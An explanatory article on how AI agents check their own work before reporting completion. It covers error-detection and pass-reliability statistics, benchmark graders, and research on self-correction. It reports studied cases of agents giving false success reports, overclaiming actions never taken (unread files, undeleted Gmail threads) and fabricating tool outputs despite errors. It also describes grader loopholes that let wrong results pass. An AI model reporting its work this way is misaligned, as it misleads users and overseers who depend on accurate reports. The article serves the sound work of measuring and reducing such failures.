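# Self-verification by AI agents before they report that work is done

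## What an agent does when it checks its own work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a booking system. People use agents to fix software, answer customer requests and review documents. A run usually ends with a short message reporting what the agent did and whether it worked, which is often the only part anybody reads. Self-verification is whatever the agent does to check that its result is right before sending that message.

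The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It passes the model the output of each tool, sets limits on time and steps, and determines when a run ends.

### One run, in order

An agent starts with an instruction and makes a series of tool calls, reading the result of each before making the next. At some point it produces a candidate, which is a complete result that somebody could judge right or wrong as it stands, even if it is quite bad. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, a study of command-line agents, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) place this point at the earliest action that completes an attempt at the whole task, even if the agent later calls that version preliminary and rewrites it. Plans and half-built scaffolding do not count as candidates.

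A check is any step after that point that aims to find out whether the candidate meets the task. It ends in one of three verdicts: error found, no error found, or no usable answer (for example, because the test crashed or time ran out). Luo and colleagues count a check only if the agent obtains outside evidence, for example by running a test, compiling the program or opening a finished file to see whether a required line is there. Their rule excludes merely writing that the result looks correct, and it also excludes self-critique, where a model only rereads its own work. Self-critique is still an attempt to find errors, so it makes sense to call it a check and judge its usefulness separately.

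After the verdict, the agent either repairs the candidate and usually checks it again, or stops and writes its report. In the harness that Luo and colleagues used, the agent decides when to stop. The base prompt doesn't include an instruction to check, but the agents nearly always did. A harness can instead use a completion gate, a rule that prevents the agent from finishing or reporting success until a stated check has passed.

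One recorded run shows the whole sequence. The agent was asked to finish and compile an incomplete proof that n + m = m + n, written in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. It filled both gaps and saved the file as its candidate solution. When it ran the compiler, it got an error at line 13 because it had misapplied the induction hypothesis in the base case. The agent rewrote that step, compiled again, checked that the compiler had exited normally and the compiled file existed, and declared the task complete.

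To find out whether an agent's verdict was right, Luo and colleagues replay the recorded commands in a fresh environment up to the candidate and run the benchmark's official grader there. Each run then has three values: y_c, which is 1 if the candidate was correct and 0 if not; the verdict z; and y_f, the correctness of the final state. The proof run comes out as (0, error, 1). Over many runs these values give two measures:

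- error detection rate = Pr(z = error | y_c = 0), the share of wrong candidates in which the agent's check finds an error;
- pass reliability = Pr(y_c = 1 | z = no error), the share of candidates passing the check that are in fact correct.

A check's error detection rate and its pass reliability can differ widely. A check that passes everything detects no errors, but its pass reliability equals the share of candidates that were already correct, which could be fairly high on easy tasks.

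### A cancelled flight

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a flight on 14 March and refund the card used to pay for it. The customer paid with a card ending in 4417 but has since added one ending in 9032, which the airline's system treats as the default. The agent finds the booking, calls the cancellation tool, then calls the refund tool without naming a card. The refund tool returns "refund processed". The candidate result is a cancelled booking and a $240 refund on its way to the wrong card.

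There are several ways to check this:

- A test is a small program that compares the outcome with fixed expectations, such as a booking status of "cancelled" and a refund of $240.
- With a read-back, the agent fetches the booking and payment records again and looks at what they now contain, including the card number on the refund.
- The action log lists the calls the agent made and what each returned, so a look at it confirms that a refund call took place.
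- In a self-critique the model goes over its own reasoning and draft reply and asks what it might have got wrong.
- A separate reviewer, either another model or a person, sets the customer's request next to the result, perhaps with access to the booking system and perhaps without.

The test passes unless its author included the card number. The log shows a refund call with no card named, but only someone already looking for that omission is likely to notice it. Self-critique might catch the error if the model happens to consider what refund tools do by default, but nothing in its context prompts it to. The read-back comes closest because it shows "9032", but the agent still needs something to compare that number with.

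The source of that expected result is the oracle. For the refund, it could be the original charge, which lists card 4417, or the agent's own idea of what the customer meant. The choice matters a lot if the agent made a misreading (it misunderstood the task) rather than a slip (it made an error in carrying the task out). Suppose the agent took "the card I paid with" to mean the card now on file, 9032. If it checks the refund against its own interpretation, it will read back 9032, as it expected, and approve a refund to the wrong card.

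### False success, overclaims and honest failure

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) defines false success as a report that a task succeeded when the actual outcome shows that it did not. In one example, an airline agent announces a refund of $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of it. An honest failure also leaves the task undone, but the agent admits it, for instance by telling the customer that it can't make the refund and passing the case to a human. The customer then knows about the failure and can do something about it.

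An agent overclaims when it reports an action, or a degree of completion, that its own record contradicts. The standard case in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. The researchers gave agents sets of files to review and used the tool calls to determine which files had reached the model. If some had not, the agent could admit the gap in its report, not mention it, or claim a full review. Only the explicit false claim counts as an overclaim, though Smyth and colleagues also class silence about the gap as misleading.

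False success and overclaiming overlap, but a report of success is false if it conflicts with the state of the world and an overclaim if it conflicts with the agent's log. The misdirected refund is a false success without an overclaim, because the agent's message is consistent with its log. If the money had gone to the right card but the agent had falsely added that it had checked the payment record, the report would have been an overclaim on a successful task.

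Wrong results with clean logs are not rare. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) looked at runs on a benchmark where agents fill in plans, such as a week of meals, one slot at a time. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents called done, the plan still contained a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts were accurate, because a receipt confirms only that a value was written, whether or not it was the right one.

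Other classifications make the same distinction. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on business software, has one error type for claiming completion despite contrary evidence and another for claiming an action that is absent from the trace. Many cases fit both. In a run that *AgentDecept* (2026) describes, an agent assigned to clean up a Gmail account used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Users encounter smaller versions in ordinary work. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, one user reported finding that one of 15 supposedly updated files contained a new function that nothing called.

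### Mistakes, claims made without looking, and lies

An agent that reports a refund to the original card when the money went elsewhere may have wrongly assumed that the refund tool uses the original card, and taken "refund processed" to fit that assumption. It may instead have never considered which card was refunded, and mentioned the original card because messages about refunds tend to end that way. Or it may have seen in the payment record that the money went to a different card and lied about it.

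Research distinguishes lies from honest mistakes and from claims made without checking. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying in a standard way, as making a statement one believes is false with the intention that the receiver accept it as true. An agent can therefore be mistaken and still honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) covers claims made without checking, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for speech produced with disregard for whether it is true. It proposes an index of how far a model's statements ignore its internal beliefs, which is low for an honest mistake and high for indifference to the truth.

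The boundary between indifference and deception is less clear than these definitions suggest. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as a false signal that reliably causes a false belief, leads the receiver to act on it, and actually or potentially benefits the sender. Indifferent claims that benefit the agent only incidentally are still bullshit. But an agent whose training rewarded it for ending confidently could meet this functional definition without having anything we would call a plan to mislead.

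The remedy for a false claim depends on its cause. Better evidence can correct a mistaken belief, and an agent that made a claim without checking can be required to check. Neither helps much against a lie, since a lying agent already has the evidence. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gives some evidence that lies are not the usual cause, at least in its setting. Its agents sometimes asserted values that a failed tool had never returned, and how often they did this depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response flagged the failure. Agents that received an explicit failure notice reported it honestly, whereas an agent trying to hide failures would presumably hide the flagged ones too. This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In another run from *AgentDecept*, where agents work under pressure, a model made up tool outputs and return numbers for an Amazon order despite authentication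 and API errors.

Most studies measure the mismatch between an agent's report and what actually happened, and their methods cannot detect the intent behind it. Advani compares closing messages with the database. Smyth and colleagues use a definition that requires no inference about intent. *DecepEval* (2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring intent. Its judge may call a report deceptive only if the agent had received the relevant true information and the judge has ruled out ordinary error, tool failure and honest disclosure. The judge also must not infer hidden reasoning. These rules exclude agents that never had the facts, but they seem unable to distinguish an agent that overlooked a line in its own log from one that concealed it.

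MASK tests a model's belief directly by asking about the same proposition under pressure and again in a neutral setting. This is harder to do for the refund, where the relevant belief is about one payment in the middle of one run. Even *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a blunt essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research about models that stop early and claim to have finished, alleges misalignment only in a "behavioral sense" and puts the word "try" in quotation marks.

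### What makes a check independent

If the same model interprets the task, produces the result and judges the outcome, one error can affect all three steps. A check is partly independent when at least one of these steps relies on something other than that model.

An agent's check can bring in new information, such as a compiler error or a payment record fetched after the refund. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its answer without such information, using only the question and its own earlier output. A check can also bring in a different reader, who interprets "the card I paid with" without having followed the agent's reasoning. Or it can use a different oracle, which is a source for the expected result other than the agent's own understanding, such as the original charge or a test that somebody wrote before the run.

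| Check on the refund | New information from the world | Different reader | Different oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test written by the agent | Yes, once it runs | No | No |
| Read-back | Yes | No | Only if the agent compares it with the original charge |
| Action log | No, the agent has received it all before | No | No |
| Self-critique | No | No | No |
| Separate reviewer | Only with access to the records | Yes | Only if the reviewer looks up the original charge |

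A check can be useful even if every entry in its row is "no". The action log adds no new information, but an agent needs it to catch a report that claims more than was done. A check with a "yes" can still miss a mistake, because a second model with similar training may well misread the request the same way the agent did.

### How benchmarks decide what really happened

Researchers can count false reports only if they know the true outcome of each run. Much of the evidence comes from four test beds, each of which determines that outcome differently.

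- SWE-bench, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, asks for fixes to 2,294 real problems in open-source Python projects; the fix counts if it passes the tests that the original human fix turned from failing to passing, along with tests of existing behaviour.
- Terminal-Bench, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it, has 89 command-line tasks, each in a container (a sealed-off computing environment) with a test suite that checks whether the agent completed the task.
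- tau2-bench, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, puts agents in conversation with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers and judges success mainly by the final state of the databases.
- AppWorld consists of 750 tasks across nine simulated everyday apps, and the grader compares the final database with hand-written assertions, as *ProST* (2025) explains.

The design of these test beds affects what they can measure. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as a variant of SWE-bench aimed at more reliable problems, and SWE-bench Pro as one aimed at longer and harder problems. In AppWorld, the agent closes a task by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani could identify false successes without interpreting prose. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and can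 check for itself whether the phone's mobile data works. Advani found that false success was far rarer in these tasks, but a single domain of this kind isn't enough to establish the cause.

The graders are also checks, with their own oracles and gaps. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human-written tests in SWE-bench are often insufficient, so a patch can pass without resolving the problem. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of tau2-bench, requires the final database to match a single annotated outcome. The paper points out that an agent can reach that outcome and still break the rules, for example by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed.

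Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, deliberately looked for side effects that the benchmarks' official tests miss. One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich took the correct solution and repeated its last request, so that one coworker received two. The official tests still passed. Abrich's separate check caught the duplicate by counting the changes and comparing the count with that of a correct run. Both checks could read the same database, so the separate check was independent only in how it judged correctness.

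When a grader passes a wrong result, the evaluation counts an agent that reported success as truthful, so the measured rate of false success is too low. A grader that rejects valid work makes the rate too high.

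## How much a passed check shows

Luo and colleagues graded the candidate in each run as well as the final state, so they could compare the agents' verdicts with the right answers. About half of the candidates that passed the agents' own checks were wrong.

### Ten agents on 89 terminal tasks

The tasks came from TerminalBench2.1, a revision of Terminal-Bench that corrected 28 of its 89 tasks. Some of the old faults would have spoiled a study like this one, because an agent could follow the instructions, check its work properly and still fail. In one task, the instructions asked for PostgreSQL while the tests expected Spark SQL (Terminal-Bench, 2026). A model gets no credit for a task unless it passes every test, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026).

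Luo and colleagues ran ten models on the 89 tasks, three times each, which gave 2,669 recorded runs (one was unavailable). The models ranged from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all used the same harness, Terminus-2. Three language models, acting as judges, read each recording without seeing the grade, marked the tool call that completed the first candidate, and classified what the first check showed. Replaying a run up to that call and grading the result worked in 98% of attempts.

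The judges' instructions limited each verdict to the first round of checks on the first candidate, up to the first repair. The judges recorded an error whenever the output visibly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent failed to notice. They recorded a pass if a check succeeded on its own terms, even a very narrow one, such as listing a directory to confirm that a file exists. The detection figures may therefore include errors that the agents missed, and the passes include some from checks too narrow to rely on.

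### What the first check found

Each checked candidate falls into one of these cells:

| | Error found | No error found | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidate | Detected error | Missed error | Undecided |
| Correct candidate | False alarm | Correct pass | Undecided |

The rates below come from these cells, except the first, which is how often agents checked at all, and the last, which also depends on the final grade. Luo and colleagues averaged each rate over each model's three runs, then over the ten models, so every model has equal weight.

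| Rate | What it measures | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check attempted | Share of candidates that the agent checks | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Usable verdict | Share of attempted checks that find an error or pass | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Error detection rate | Share of wrong candidates in which the check finds an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Error-signal precision | Share of error verdicts where the candidate is in fact wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
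| Correct-pass rate | Share of correct candidates that pass | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Pass reliability | Share of passing candidates that are in fact correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Repair success rate | Share of detected errors that the agent turns into a correct final result | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

These agents checked almost everything, and when a check found an error, there usually was one. But nearly four in ten wrong candidates still got through. The reasons, which later sections cover, include weak tests and misread tasks.

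The language-model judges are one source of uncertainty. On 20 runs that people had reviewed and corrected, the judges were 77% to 87% accurate. In 74% of runs, all three agreed exactly on where the candidate was complete, and in 85% they agreed on the labels for the check and its verdict. A majority vote settled most disagreements, but some wrong labels must remain. If these errors are random, they make the checks look less informative than they were. One judge, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten agents.

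The harness also matters. Harbor's *Terminus-2* documentation describes a deliberately simple design in which the model has one tool, an interactive terminal session, and never asks a user for input. Luo and colleagues accept that other harnesses may change how often agents check and in what form. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence of this in *Done, But Still Working*, where they ran Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. It got a passing result from the project's tests at some point in 60% of runs in one harness and 90% in the other. Harnesses also change final scores. Vals AI lists GPT-5.5 at 76.40% on TerminalBench2.1 with Terminus-2 and at 57.30% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness.

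### Why pass reliability depends on the agent's accuracy

A model can catch more of its own errors than another model and still have less reliable passes. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, found an error in 70% of its wrong candidates, while GPT-5.5 did so in only 50%. But candidates that passed GPT-5.5's checks were correct 64% of the time, compared with only 30% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The explanation is that the two models started from very different places. GPT-5.5's first candidate was correct in 49% of runs, and Qwen3.5-9B's in 12%. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once the evidence is in, shows how this enters the calculation. Let

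- a be the initial accuracy, the share of candidates that are correct;
- c be the correct-pass rate;
- d be the error detection rate.

A share a of all candidates are correct, and a fraction c of those pass, so correct passes make up ac of the total. The wrong candidates make up 1 − a, and a fraction 1 − d of those pass (ignoring the fewer than 1% of checks that gave no usable answer). Pass reliability is the correct passes divided by all passes:

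pass reliability = ac / (ac + (1 − a)(1 − d))

Take c = 0.90 and d = 0.61, close to the averages in the study. If 30% of candidates are correct to begin with,

0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.39) = 0.270 / 0.543 ≈ 0.50.

If 80% are correct,

0.80 × 0.90 / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.39) = 0.720 / 0.798 ≈ 0.90.

Work that passes the same check is about equally likely to be right or wrong in one case and fairly likely to be right in the other. With each model's own rates, the formula gives 29% for Qwen3.5-9B and 64% for GPT-5.5, very close to what Luo and colleagues measured.

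The odds that a candidate is correct are the number of correct candidates for each wrong one. A pass multiplies these odds by c / (1 − d), here 0.90 / 0.39, or about 2.3. This factor depends only on the check. At a = 0.30 the odds go from 0.43 to about 1, and at a = 0.80 from 4 to about 9. If correct and wrong candidates passed equally often (c = 1 − d), the factor would be 1 and a pass would carry no information.

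The same reasoning applies to the error verdicts, whose 92.65% precision is partly due to most of these candidates being wrong. With the same c and d but a = 0.80, errors found in wrong candidates would make up 0.20 × 0.61 = 0.122 of all candidates and false alarms 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.080, so only about 60% of error verdicts would be right. If c and d stay the same, a more accurate agent's passes are more reliable and its error verdicts less so.

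The effect also appears in newer agents on harder work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent built a software feature in stages, adding to its own earlier code. Hidden tests scored every stage, but the agents never saw the results. Overall, 50.4% of stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 52.7% of stages where the agent's last test of its own had passed. A pass on the agent's own test therefore multiplied the odds of passing the hidden tests by only about 1.1.

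| Previous stage | All stages that pass the hidden tests | Stages that pass among those whose own last test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

False passes rose from 28.7% after a successful stage to 75.5% after a failed one, and nearly all of that difference existed before the agent ran any test. The comparison with the terminal study isn't exact, because Wang and colleagues looked at the last test before the agent finished, while Luo and colleagues looked at the first check. By the last test, an agent may already have fixed the errors its tests could detect, so the remaining errors would mostly be ones the tests can't detect.

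Pass reliability alone is therefore weak evidence of how good a check is. Yang and colleagues collected runs from eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. When the agent's own tests had passed, the hidden tests still failed in about 30% of runs. This looks better than the terminal result, but that could be because the tasks were easier, the tests were stronger, or both.

### Stronger agents leave harder errors

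When a changed from 0.30 to 0.80, c and d were assumed to stay fixed. Diagnostic tests in medicine involve a similar assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a test's sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, whereas what a positive or negative result means depends on how common the disease is. If having the disease corresponds to being a wrong candidate, sensitivity corresponds to d and specificity to c.

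The assumption is only approximate even there. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* finds that as a disease becomes rarer in modeled populations, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, with variation of around 30%. One explanation is that in a healthier population, more of the sick are borderline cases, which are harder to detect.

Something similar seems to happen with agents. In the terminal study, the four models whose first candidates were correct more than 40% of the time had detection rates between 49% and 58%, compared with 63% to 72% for the other six. Luo and colleagues don't report a correlation between initial accuracy and detection, but calculating it from their per-model figures gives about −0.87.

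We can't tell from these figures whether stronger models check less thoroughly or make errors that are harder to find, because there were only ten models and each checked its own work. *Variation in Verification* (2025) separates the two explanations by having each of 15 models judge answers from each of 15 models. When the judge stayed the same, wrong answers from stronger models were harder to recognise. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

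*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance that a check accepts a wrong result as dependent on the particular error. A check may catch random faults very well and still accept the mistakes its own agent tends to make, so the paper argues for measuring the check on that agent's errors. The detection rate, d, may be far too high if it is measured on artificially planted bugs.

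At a = 0.80 and c = 0.90, lowering d from 0.61 to 0.50 reduces pass reliability from 90% to 88%, and lowering it to 0.30 reduces it to 84%. Pass reliability still depends mostly on initial accuracy, so passes from a highly accurate agent should be fairly reliable even if its remaining errors are hard to find. The leading model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5, had a final score of 87.64% on 1 October 2026, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since replaced that version. But an agent that is highly accurate on one set of tasks may be less accurate on another. In the staged coding work of Wang and colleagues, the same model passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of whole features.

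### False claims per task and per claim

Suppose an agent uses its check in the simplest way and claims success only if the candidate passes. It withholds any flagged result, or reports that it could not finish. With c = 0.90 and d = 0.61, a hundred tasks come out as follows:

| Per 100 tasks | a = 0.30, claims everything | a = 0.30, withholds flagged work | a = 0.80, claims everything | a = 0.80, withholds flagged work |
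|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of success | 100 | 54 | 100 | 80 |
| False claims | 70 | 27 | 20 | 8 |
| Share of claims that are false | 70% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Correct results withheld | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

At a = 0.30, the check removes 43 of the 70 false claims, which is a large improvement, but each of the 54 claims that pass still has only an even chance of being true. A vendor could honestly advertise the reduction in false claims while customers complained about how many remained.

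The check removes a fraction d of the wrong results, so the number of false claims per task falls by that fraction whatever the initial accuracy, a. How much the proportion of claims that are false falls depends on a as well. Somebody deciding whether to act on a single report needs that proportion, while the number per task suits somebody counting the total damage from a thousand automated refunds.

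Statisticians have names for these quantities. In selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of cases the system answers and selective risk is its expected loss on those, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models (2026)* defines them. If each false claim counts as a loss of one, then

false claims per task = coverage × false claims per claim.

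An agent can make fewer false claims per task just by claiming success less often, even if its judgment is no better. This happens in practice. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran browser agents on websites with deliberate complications, such as a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. Agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro declared nearly every run finished, and 54% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of runs finished, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed.

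Gemini had about 54 false completions per hundred tasks, and the two Claude models had 36 to 38, but the rate per declaration was almost the same for all three. Most runs without a declaration weren't admissions of failure, since a run in this benchmark could also end when the agent ran out of steps or time, or when the harness hit an error. Yin and colleagues note that an agent can take the completion action without claiming success, so these counts are upper limits on false success reports.

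### What happens after the verdict

Most agents don't withhold flagged work. They try to repair it, which changes the calculation, because a repair can rescue a wrong candidate or break a correct one. Luo and colleagues split final accuracy accordingly:

final accuracy = initial accuracy + wrong-to-right changes − right-to-wrong changes

where each term is a share of all runs. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy went from 31.93% for the first candidates to 57.34% for the final results, a gain of 25.4 points. The smallest gain was 14.6 points, for Qwen3.5-9B, and the largest 36.5, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So although a pass meant little, the work that followed the first candidate was worth a great deal.

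Repairs of errors that the first check exposed account for about 18 or 19 points of the 25.4-point gain, a rough estimate made by multiplying each model's share of wrong candidates by its detection and repair rates. The rest must have come mainly from wrong candidates that passed the first check but that the agent fixed anyway, after a later check or in further editing.

Repair success and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 across the models. The correlation would be high even if repair were not a separate skill, because successful repairs count toward final accuracy, and a model that knows how to do a task is likely to be better both at doing it and at fixing it. Better repair may still be the way to improve agents, but the correlation does not establish this.

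The averages also allow a rough comparison between repairing failed work and withholding it. If the agents had stopped at the first check and claimed only what passed, a hundred tasks would have produced about 29 true claims and 26 false ones. If they had kept repairing to the end and claimed success every time, there would have been 57 true claims and 43 false ones. The 43 is a worst case, because Luo and colleagues graded results and not closing messages. Repair nearly doubles the useful output, but it leaves more false claims per task unless the agent admits the failures it can't fix.

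Right-to-wrong changes become more important as agents improve. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), which studies models revising answers without outside feedback, separates a recovery rate r, the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, from a harm rate h, the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)r − ah.

If revision fixes 20% of wrong answers (r = 0.20) and breaks 5% of correct ones (h = 0.05), it adds 12.5 points to accuracy when 30% of answers start out correct (a = 0.30). At a = 0.80 it adds nothing, because the answers it fixes and the answers it breaks each make up 4% of the total. In the terminal study, the three models that Luo and colleagues trained further to check and repair their work turned a correct candidate into a wrong result in fewer than 2% of runs.

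Continued editing had less favorable results in software repair. Yang and colleagues replayed recorded runs and scored the intermediate versions of the code with hidden tests. For most of the models whose own tests passed often enough to study, changes made after a first passing test repaired more than they broke. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they broke more than they repaired, and stopping at that first pass would have raised its share of solved tasks by 1.7 points. The same model gained the most after its first candidate on the terminal tasks. The tasks and harnesses differ, and so does the starting point. A first complete attempt is often wrong and has plenty of room to improve, whereas code that has already passed a test is more likely to be correct, and further editing risks breaking it.

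## When a model can correct itself without outside feedback

When the terminal agents in the last section repaired a wrong candidate, they usually had feedback to work from, such as a compiler error. Many tasks provide no such feedback. No error message appears when a contract summary leaves out a clause or an itinerary has the wrong date. The model can still reread what it wrote and try to improve it, which is called intrinsic self-correction. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this works.

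### Generate, critique, revise

The usual procedure has three steps. The model first answers a question. It then receives a prompt containing the question and its answer, with an instruction to look for problems. Finally, it is prompted to answer again using that critique. The last two steps can repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until the model finds no problems. In some versions, the model writes a new answer without first writing a critique.

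Two methods from 2023 made this loop popular. In Self-Refine, a single model writes the answer, the feedback and the revision. In Reflexion, the model turns the outcome of a failed attempt into written advice for its next one. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Self-Refine's average gain across tasks was 20%, although it gained much less in mathematics. Optimism about such methods was high at the time. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) quotes the Reflexion paper on an "emergent property of self-reflection" and traces much of the optimism to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

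*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) begins with the question of why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct answer in the first place. One possible reply is that a model writes from left to right, so it has the whole answer in view only on a second pass. That makes self-correction possible in principle, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

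### Taking away the answer key

Huang and colleagues used three sets of questions on which earlier studies had reported gains. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, which the models had to recall from memory. The earlier studies had used an answer key to decide when to stop, so a model revised an answer only if it was wrong. Huang and colleagues first reproduced the gains with the answer key and then removed it.

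| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Revised, with answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

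If an answer key is used to decide which answers the model revises, right answers stay unchanged and wrong ones get another try. On multiple-choice questions, this makes some gain almost inevitable. Stechly and colleagues point out that a very simple program can solve such a question by never repeating a rejected option. Without the key, GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA after one round of revision. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards one of them.

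In one example, the revision was useful. A host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the quarter twice and calculated a cost of $18, then corrected the error on review and got $24. In the other example, the model correctly calculated that a month of yogurt costs $75, but its review wrongly identified a mistake.

Accuracy figures alone can't show how often a model fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, worked out what they imply for GPT-4 on the 200 GSM8K problems that Huang and colleagues sampled. GPT-4 got 191 right at first and 195 with the answer key, so it must have fixed exactly four. Without the key it ended at 183. It had nine wrong answers to fix, so it spoiled at least 8 right answers, if it fixed none, and at most 17, if it fixed all nine.

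Revision also takes extra model calls, which could instead be used to sample several independent answers and pick the most common. Huang and colleagues compared this majority vote with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single response was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, the debate reached 83.2% and the vote 85.3%. With nine, the debate reached 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. They did not run the same comparison for the single-model loop. However, one round of that loop takes three calls and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy, while a vote among three responses raised a different version of GPT-3.5 to 82.5%. Voting requires answers that can be counted, so it doesn't work for essays.

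A third problem is that the first prompt can be less clear about the task's requirements than the feedback prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that it had to use all of them. The feedback prompt then told the model to look for missing ones. In the original experiment, revision raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues repeated it with GPT-3.5 and the same prompts, coverage rose from 53% to 61%. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, coverage was 82% before revision and 75% after.

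Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found these flaws across much of the literature up to May 2024. In their survey, no major study showed that a model's own prompted feedback improved its answers in general tasks when the first answer was produced under fair conditions. Models improved when they had reliable outside feedback, and also after fine-tuning on large amounts of correction data (a later section covers training). Kamoi and colleagues concluded that producing good feedback is the hard part, since models can usually use it once they have it.

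### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error finding and error correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and labelled the first wrong step in each, if there was one. In one solution, the fourth step leaves "hypochlorite" out of the list of words. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of cases.

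For the second test, they told PaLM 2 where the error was. The model kept everything before the wrong step, sampled a different version of that step, and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong, since a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong.

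Knowing the error's location helped a lot, although most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even then. A model that is told the location also learns that there is an error, which is much of what it learned from the answer key in the earlier studies. Tyen and colleagues simulated imperfect error-finders of varying accuracy, and on most of the puzzles the gains outweighed the losses once the error-finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time.

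Later results suggest that "can correct them" is too general. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer. Each model then wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains. The test is harder than simple correction in one respect, because the model has to turn its insight into a hint that helps on a fresh attempt, but many of the hints were too general or illogical.

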